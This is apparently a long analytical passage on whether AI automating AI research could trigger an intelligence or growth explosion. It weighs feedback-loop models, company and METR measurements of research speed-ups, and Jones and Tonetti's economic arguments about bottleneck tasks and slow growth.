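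Another problem, raised by Ord, is that growth models treat improvement as continuous, although a new AI system can help to build its successor only once it exists. He calls the time it takes to get from one system to the next the generation time. Infinitely many improvements can happen before a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into four years. But if every generation takes at least a month and makes AI 10% better, AI improves at most about threefold a year.

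Ord thinks a floor of this kind is likely. He notes that a program can rewrite the instructions around an AI model in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades. This matters particularly for the 13% case, because most of its strength comes from the hardware loop, which is one of the slowest.

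Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that an unlimited number of AI researchers could work usefully at once. In his example, however many engineers work on a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. Better simulators or ways to coordinate AI systems would let more of them work in parallel, but somebody has to develop those tools first.

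In Trammell's model, the usual result holds if these tools improve at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly than technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. A measured return above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion driven by software alone, though a return below 1 still rules it out. Nobody has yet measured how fast such tools improve. Trammell suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

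Measurements taken during an explosion might not show whether it will reach a singularity either. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would grow faster than any exponential without ever reaching a singularity. Near the borderline, small differences in returns lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI ability are too rough to detect those differences. The stakes would be high even without a singularity, since, as Ord notes, a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into each year.

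### How likely is each loop to accelerate?

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill wrote their paper for Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, and put probabilities on three loops. They assume that AI has taken over all the work in a loop and ask whether each further step in AI capability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would then come faster than the last. Their probabilities are judgements informed by estimates of r:

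| Loop | Probability that it accelerates by itself | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI software | about 50% | r is around 1, possibly slightly higher |
| AI improves chip technology | about 65% | r is probably around 4, but chips may be near physical limits |
| AI and robots build more chips | about 80% | Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots |

For software, they start from the efficiency data for chess, image recognition and other programs. They raise the estimate because research also gives AI new abilities, and lower it because researchers have limited computing power for experiments. They cite Davidson and Houlden's estimate that r is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2. Both ranges extend well below and well above 1, so a probability near one half that r exceeds 1 is reasonable.

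For chip technology, they double the return of 3 to about 6, because more computing power lets developers train more capable models as well as run more copies. They then cut it to about 4, because the easiest improvements are gone. A return of 4 is far above the threshold, so the probability of only 65% reflects real doubt that past returns will last. The calibrated condition uses a single coefficient of 5, which leaves out that doubt, even though Davidson is an author of both papers.

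The argument about chip production relies least on historical data. If robots could do all the work of building chip factories and more robots, their number would keep growing at a constant rate. Any improvement they made to robot technology would raise that rate. Scarce materials could slow this growth, but innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past.

They combine loops by adding the values of r, much as in the calibrated condition. They put the probability of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of software and chip technology would accelerate by itself would already be above 80%. The 75% estimate makes sense because the loops can fail for the same reason. For example, if extra intelligence turns out to add little to research, all three loops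 will be weaker than expected.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They leave out regulation, cultural resistance and any deliberate decision to slow down, and say that including these would lower the overall probability of acceleration.

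## AI research carried out by AI

The loop through AI software could run faster than the loops through chips and robots, because it doesn't require building a factory between improvements. Companies have begun to measure the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues built a model around quantities that AI companies could report, and their first rough calibration gives the loop a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, has since estimated that models at one leading company are improving about twice as fast as they used to. Both findings can be true, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of improvement.

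### From better algorithms to more research

The model starts from algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level of ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, about 700-fold. Algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used for training together determine how capable AI is. More capable AI can do more of the research that makes algorithms more efficient.

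The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities:

loop strength = return to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency

The return to research is the r of the earlier sections and, as before, acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

In the earlier condition for a single self-improving technology, r × f > 1, better software counted as more copies of the same AI researcher. The new condition also covers AI that gets better at research, and it doesn't require counting the tasks AI has taken over. A company could in principle estimate the middle term by observing how much more research it completes with each new model.

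Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many standard tests of AI into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. On their estimates, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and they assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The condition becomes

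1 × ε × 6.5 > 1

where ε is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. It holds if ε is above about 0.15, or 15% per point.

A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort rises by about 1%. With a return of 1, this extra effort eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient, which is just enough to sustain the loop.

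The paper estimates how far AI is from that threshold using the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. In February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of just under 0.6%, then 0.3%, and the effect dies away. Reaching the threshold would have taken an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

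### How far to trust the two numbers

Two of the paper's authors, in a note for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The threshold of 15% depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates differ a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Ho (2026) puts the yearly gain for the whole training process at tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, find that pretraining has improved more slowly for small models than for the largest ones. If research effort triples every year, these estimates imply the following thresholds:

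| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, value used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold (whole training process) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the threshold falls to 7% and the loop is already strong enough, but with the estimate for small models it is far too weak. The finding by Gundlach and colleagues is also a problem for any acceleration that relies on a fixed stock of chips. If many improvements help mainly in larger models, algorithmic progress has depended partly on growth in computing power and would slow when that growth stopped.

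Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster but algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster, the return would be lower and the threshold higher.

The 9% is probably too high, because it rests on people's estimates of their own productivity, which have been badly wrong before. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the 19% has little bearing on 2026, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason for caution. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive,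 well below the figure from Anthropic's staff.

METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in a report on the risks of its models. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic itself expects that the true gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

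Even a real fourfold gain in staff output would not quadruple research effort, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and σ is 1, quadrupling staff output raises total effort by about 60%. Over 16 points, that is 3% per point, compared with 9% if effort had quadrupled.

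The paper also suggests estimating ε from spending. Older data imply that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives ε. For ε to reach 15% per point, the share would have to be at least half, even if a point is worth 30% more copies. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no published data on the share, although OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests it is rising quickly.

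That rise is one reason they think the loop is getting stronger. Another is that the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from giving little or no measurable help to giving a great deal. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the next point on the index may raise it more than the last one did. The loop's strength could therefore pass 1 even though it averaged well below 1 over the past two years.

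### Faster progress without an explosion

A loop below the threshold still adds to growth. Suppose more people and more chips would raise the index by 10 points a year without help from AI. With 9% per point, each point gained leads to almost 0.6 more, then about 0.3, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points including the first. In the long run the index would rise by 24 points a year. With 3% per point, the total is about 1.2, and the index would rise by 12 points a year.

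The pace of AI progress isn't enough to establish that it has become self-sustaining. A company's models may improve twice as fast as before while the feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, is still well below 1, the strength at which it would sustain itself. Growth in staff and chips would account for the rest of the speed-up, and progress would slow again if that growth stopped.

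### What could hold the loop back

Most of the computing power in AI research goes into experiments. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of its products. Adding more AI researchers would speed up research much less if they all had to share the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing power for experiments, using data from leading AI companies. Their estimates conflict. In one version of their model, labour and computing power are substitutes, so extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. In the other, which accounts for the growth of leading models, the two are complements, and a shortage of computing power would hold research back.

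The conflict comes down to whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a year at the size of its best model. If the next model needs ten times as much computing power, the same chips allow only 10 experiments a year at the new size. If software alone drove the acceleration, training runs would stay the same size and the company could still run about 100 experiments a year, but a hundred times as many AI researchers would have to share them.

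Past data may not show whether researchers and computing power are complements, because companies have increased their staff and their chips at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to run trials that give teams random amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If neither would help much alone but both together would help a lot, the two are complements.

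Data may be another limit. Millidge (2025) argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Some of those gains, such as filtering poor text out of the training material, can be made only once. Companies also pay for exercises that models practise on after pretraining, and AI could help produce more of these. Ho and colleagues, however, find that most algorithmic progress has made better use of the data available. If so, data is less likely to run short.

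Agents working alone may also quickly use up the easy improvements. And as Trammell argued, some research steps have to be done in order, however many AI researchers there are.

### Narrow progress and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. An AI system that is excellent at speeding up training code, for example, may still be a mediocre lawyer. The feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only narrow capability, so algorithms could improve faster and faster with little effect on the rest of the economy.

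For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms have to keep making AI better at work outside AI research. If each doubling of efficiency adds less to broad capability than the one before, broad capability may not accelerate even if the doublings come faster. This could happen if other kinds of work depend on data that AI companies don't have. The authors expect any near-term acceleration to be strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics. But they note that a narrow system might discover something that would help with everything else, such as a method of learning from very few examples.

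AI could also speed up some parts of AI research more than others. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, AI might be able to improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut the computing power needed from 100 units to 55, so training would be about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making it a million times as efficient would still only about double overall efficiency. Progress would be fast at first, then slow as the other process came to account for most of the computing power still needed. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

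A period of rapid growth can also end because an algorithm has little room left to improve. If a program already uses 50% of what a chip can do, research can at most double its speed on that chip. The authors expect the largest early gains in work that is cheap to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller early gains in designing new kinds of model, where each test is expensive. Early acceleration is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

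### If AI did all the research labour

The calibration applies to companies in which people still run the research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider a later stage, when AI does all the thinking. They argue that progress could then speed up through software alone, with a fixed stock of chips, because no slow human step would be left in the feedback loop. A weak loop today doesn't rule this out, because the tasks people still do may be holding it back.

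The estimates of the return to software research quoted earlier leave the outcome open. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from their central value of 1.2. They guess there is about a 60% chance that the acceleration would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

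Experiments matter a great deal when the return is this close to 1. If they account for 40% of research effort, σ is 1 and the number of experiments stays fixed, a return of 1.2 gives a loop strength of 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so that the same chips run more of them. If this increased the number of experiments as fast as the number of AI researchers grew, the loop strength would stay at 1.2. The case for a software-only acceleration therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from experiments that are small or use little compute, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict on this point.

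### What AI companies have measured

Most of the published data on how AI affects AI research comes from the companies themselves, and the figures tend to be smaller the more of the research process they cover. The largest is for a small task with a fixed goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make the code that trains a small AI system as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. A burst of rapid growth would also show up first on this kind of task.

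In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day to the company's software as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of those lines. Anthropic says productivity almost certainly rose less than eightfold.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what the eightfold increase in code implies for research. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build, then even instant coding would only double the amount of code they produced. An eightfold increase means that code now needs less of this other work on average. One explanation is that engineers now write a lot of code that previously wasn't worth the time. Anthropic's examples include fixing old faults that staff had put off for years.

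AI has also completed a whole research project, although people chose the problem and how to score it. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the problem of using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

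Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgment on open-ended problems. It collected 129 moments in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won about 20% of the time. The results are useful for comparing the two models, but the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because those 129 moments were chosen for the researchers' mistakes.

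In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research AI carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from level 0, where no AI is involved, to level 5, where AI works without people. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at level 4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the August work was at level 5. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how staff did them, and had another Claude assign the levels.

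A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain by rating errors alone. But the index counts work, not its value, so using it as the automated share f in the earlier formulas would require knowing how much each task matters. Using one Claude to rate another's work could also bias the index's level.

OpenAI has published less information that can be compared. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI claims strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028.

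People's attention is already in short supply at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents directed by staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (Business Today), citing the same study, reports that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Much of the extra AI labour is therefore idle, which helps explain why large gains on single tasks lead to much smaller gains for the company.

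### An outside estimate of the overall pace

The best estimate of the speed-up across Anthropic as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

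METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considers that figure very uncertain. In most of this work, AI assisted people rather than replacing them.

A doubling is close to the loop model's prediction at 9% per point and well above its prediction at 3%. Either AI raises research effort by more than the cautious reading suggests, or the index exaggerates the improvement. METR acknowledges that the index may exaggerate, because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison.

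The same report contains the highest figure for individual productivity. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable unreleased model put their gain at about twelvefold, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort really doubled between the two models, the loop would be above the 15% threshold, provided the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points higher on the ECI. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company in proportion.

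Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace. Its technical report on the model Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

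The result is hard to check because it relies on unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, acknowledges that someone who looks only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

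Even so, the estimate is a reason to expect faster progress. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, was to triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among people with a strong forecasting record. Doubling the pace of progress on the ECI corresponds to effective compute growing about twice as fast, so by METR's estimate one company had achieved a good part of that tripling by October 2026.

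METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the following twelve months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about the possible limits several times during the investigation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the findings. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

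## The tasks that cannot yet be automated

Even if Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, most of the economy still depends on work that AI can't do. Economists who expect slow growth from AI mostly argue that as machines make everything else cheap, the remaining human tasks take up a growing share of total spending and eventually limit how fast the whole economy grows.

### Baumol's cost disease

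In the 1960s the economist William Baumol used a version of this argument to explain why the performing arts kept getting more expensive. Performing a string quartet still takes four musicians about as long as it did when the piece was written, while factory workers produce more every year and earn more. Musicians' pay has to rise too, to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

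Suppose people spend half their income on a sector whose productivity grows 4% a year and half on a sector whose productivity never grows. Overall productivity then grows 2% a year. If the elasticity of substitution σ between the two products is below 1, the first product's price falls faster than the quantity people buy rises, so its share of spending shrinks. Once that share has fallen to 10%, overall productivity grows only 0.4% a year, even though the first sector's productivity still grows 4%.

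Computers have followed this pattern. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of American business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously.

The image of the weak link comes from a related theory, Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of 1993. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains that the model is named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Their failure was enough to destroy the shuttle, even if every other part worked perfectly.

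### What infinite productivity is worth

Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for an extreme case. Suppose some tasks account for a share s of all costs, and machines become infinitely productive at them while nothing else changes. In the standard production function,

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = term for these tasks + term for all other tasks

and each term's share of the sum equals its share of costs. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so tasks with infinite output contribute a term of zero. That leaves 1−s of the original sum, and solving for Y gives

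new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Labour receives about two thirds of income, so if half of all labour is cognitive work that a person could do remotely on a computer, its share is one third. The formula gives these gains:

| σ | Infinite software (s = 2%) | Infinite cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
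| 0.75 | 6% | 3.4 times the output |
| 0.9 | 20% | 38 times the output |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

(Jones and Tonetti round the 19% down to 18%.) With σ at 0.5 or below, free and unlimited software makes the country at most about 2% richer. As σ approaches 1, the gains grow without limit.

Charles Jones has published another calculation of this kind, in which AI replaces cognitive labour worth half of all inputs. Conversable Economist reports that output rises by 19%, which matches the formula when σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.3, the gain would be 35%.

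Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. Those estimates should be an upper limit on σ, because they also include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. The falling income share of computers also suggests that σ is below 1. But all of this evidence comes from earlier machines, and the table shows how much the results depend on the exact value of σ once AI does a large share of the work.

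### What automation has contributed so far

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much past growth came from automation. In their model, people and machines each have their own productivity at every task, and firms switch to machines once these become cheaper. People and machines cost the same at the moment of switching, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because productivity at the task then grows at the machines' rate.

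Total factor productivity growth then has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital share × machines' advantage

Baseline growth is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus anything the model doesn't explain. Machines' advantage is how much faster machines improve than people do. In American private business, TFP grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and the average capital share was 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate that baseline growth was −0.1% a year or less and that machines' advantage was 3.6 percentage points a year or more. By these estimates, better machines account for all of the TFP growth.

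They then estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving as they did, at least 87% of TFP growth would have been lost. Machines would have become much better at the tasks they already performed, but those tasks would have shrunk to almost nothing as a share of costs, as in Baumol's argument. If automation had instead stopped in 1987, retail and software would each have lost at least half of their later TFP growth, and computer manufacturing at least a fifth.

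In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar by the two economists, Balsinde (2026) notes that automation also spreads capital thin, because the same machines have to cover more tasks. This helps explain why the standard measure of how effectively the economy uses capital fell by 1% a year after 1950, even though machines were improving.

### Where the automation rate comes from

These results depend on how quickly machines have taken over tasks from people, a figure no statistical office collects. Jones and Tonetti estimated it using ChatGPT's research tool. They asked the tool to list essential tasks in each sector (100 in carmaking, for example) that a person could do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then had it estimate how far firms had automated each task at intervals of about ten years, and averaged the answers.

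By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

The results depend heavily on the 1.7% automation rate. Output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew 2.3% a year. Workers' ability to concentrate on fewer tasks contributed to this growth. In the model, that contribution equals the automation rate divided by 1−σ, or 1.7/0.7 = 2.4%. Subtracting it from 2.3% leaves the baseline of −0.1%, so machines must have produced all of the TFP growth.

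If the true rate was half as high, concentration explains only 1.2% and the baseline rises to 1.1%, so machines account for almost none of the 1.2% TFP growth. In the paper's own test, halving the rate cuts the minimum estimate of machines' advantage from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Changing σ matters less. The minimum is 2.2 points when σ is 0.1 and 6.2 points when σ is 0.5.

These are minimum estimates because Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate first have, on average, high labour costs. They assume this because work that people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines. If they're right, the true advantage could be well above 0.1 even at the halved rate, but the data would no longer show it.

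In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT figures the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to check that the answers are consistent. Repetition would catch random errors but not a bias shared by all the answers, such as a tendency to describe automation as steadier or more complete than it was. Historians of a few industries could check a sample of the answers against company records.

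### Two simulations of the future

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add the feedback loop through research, in which new ideas also determine how quickly firms automate tasks. In their model, the return to research, r, is one third, and people get better at their own tasks by 0.5% a year.

In the first simulation, AI continues past trends, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 percentage points. Each simulation has three possible endings: machines eventually do everything, 3% of tasks always need people, or the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

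In the version of the paper dated 29 March 2026, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075 if past trends continue, though the paper's graph seems to reach 2.5% nearer 2060. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. The three scenarios look the same for about 75 years, after which growth explodes if machines can do everything and sinks towards 0.5% if some tasks always need people.

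In a simulation where the whole economy improves like computing, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the real economy's historical rate.

The figures have changed with each revision. In January, the projected gain by 2060 if past trends continue was 19% rather than 13%. In slides presented in May, Jones put it at 15% and raised growth in 2040 in the faster simulation from just under 10% to 13%.

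The first simulation is also very sensitive to the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti give a rough rule for the strength of its feedback loop:

loop strength ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of output

With improvement in people at 0.5%, an automation rate of 1.7% and output growth of 3%, the rule gives a loop strength of about 1. The more exact figure is 0.95, which implies that growth in income per person would settle at 19% a year, though only after a very long time. With half the automation rate, the rule gives about 0.57, and growth would settle at about 1.3%, lower than today's. Even if people's improvement accounted for the whole 1.1% baseline, the loop strength would be about 0.77 and growth about 3.4%. The claim that automation will speed up growth at all therefore depends heavily on ChatGPT's history of automation.

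### Weak links inside research

The simulations treat research like any other use of output, so its tasks are automated at the same pace as tasks in the rest of the economy. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), by Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2017 model with Aghion and Charles Jones, looks at research separately. According to Charles Jones and Tonetti, it studies the cost shares of research tasks and suggests that bottlenecks can limit growth even when AI automates research itself.

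In plant breeding, for example, a team that wants wheat to survive drought has to choose which genes to alter, grow the altered plants through a dry season, analyse the measurements and decide whether to try again. Suppose choosing genes and analysing data make up 40% of the cost, and AI does both instantly for nothing, but the team still has to wait for the wheat to grow. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives a 25% rise in effective research effort. If the same happened in every field, technology would eventually be about 7% better, with r at 0.32. If AI did 90% of the work by cost, research effort would rise 2.7-fold and technology would end up about 37% better.

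This calculation counts only the amount of work. If AI also picked better genes, as it picked better molecules in the drug search, the gain could be much larger than 25%.

Other fields have their own bottlenecks, such as clinical trials in medicine and computing power for experiments in AI research. Jones gives the example of statistical work, where computers invert matrices quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Choosing hypotheses seems likely to be automated sooner than tending field trials, since AI already proposes hypotheses in self-driving laboratories.

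### Objections to the slow forecast

Coey (2026) responded to the January version in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. He considers the paper a reasonable account of past automation, but sees little in the model specific to AI and doubts that it will change any optimist's mind. He suggests several changes.

In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In reality, inventors have a strong reason to work on automating scarce tasks, because those tasks are expensive. But they had the same reason from 1950 to 2023, and the measured automation rate already includes whatever they achieved. Directing invention at scarce tasks would speed up growth only if AI made them easier to automate than before.

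Coey also proposes adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. The model already lets machines completely replace people at any task where machines are cheaper, so digital workers would matter only if they could do things that other machines can't.

His point about AI improving itself seems stronger. The model has a single stock of ideas with a return of one third, but estimates are around 1 for software and several times higher for chips. In a model that kept these fields separate, AI could improve far faster than the rest of technology. One would still need to show that better AI takes over human tasks sooner.

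Coey also doubts that people and machines divide tasks as cleanly as the model assumes. An electrician might work with an AI system that finds the fault, but in the model, better computers improve only the tasks that computers do. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% improvement in people's own work by introspection, guided by the low baseline in their data. If AI assistance raised it to 2%, long-run growth would also rise from 0.5% to 2%, even if some tasks were never automated. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

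Another reply is that people would reorganise their work around the scarce tasks, whereas the formula for infinite productivity leaves displaced workers idle. If AI did half of all labour, and everyone it displaced moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, labour in those tasks would double. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. This larger gain would still happen only once, and the two simulations already allow for workers moving in this way.

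Firms can also redesign a process so that it needs less of the scarce task. How quickly they will do so is uncertain, and Conversable Economist counts slow organisational and political change among the weak links. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that automating a task with AI has a fixed cost, such as training or adapting a model, so AI has less advantage over people when there is less of the task to do. A factory that needs an unusual inspection twice a week may keep a person for it even if AI could learn the job. Firms could spread the fixed cost by pooling such work, or reduce it by using general AI that needs little extra training for each new task.

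### The race between automation and weak links

Jones and Tonetti's own equations show why fast enough automation could overcome the weak links, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found. When the labour share is stable,

growth in income per person ≈ people's improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)

apart from any growth the model doesn't explain. With σ at 0.3, the measured rate of 1.7% contributes 2.4 points a year. To reach growth of 30% a year, machines would have to take over about 18% of the remaining human tasks annually, roughly ten times as many. For growth to explode, the rate has to keep rising, so that human tasks disappear faster and faster. Machines don't have to finish the last one at any particular date. In the faster simulation growth explodes even when the share of human tasks only approaches zero.

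The two camps can therefore agree that σ is 0.3 and still expect very different growth, because they assume different automation rates. Jones and Tonetti start their simulations at historical rates of 1.7% and 4% a year and let them rise gradually. Optimists assume that general-purpose AI will push the rate up steeply within a few years, including for physical work.

The blog Bayesian Investor argued this in July 2026. Its author expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's faster scenario. On this view, σ stops mattering for human labour because the weak links left after 2030 will mostly be things like energy. The forecast assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work, but the evidence offered for this is weak.

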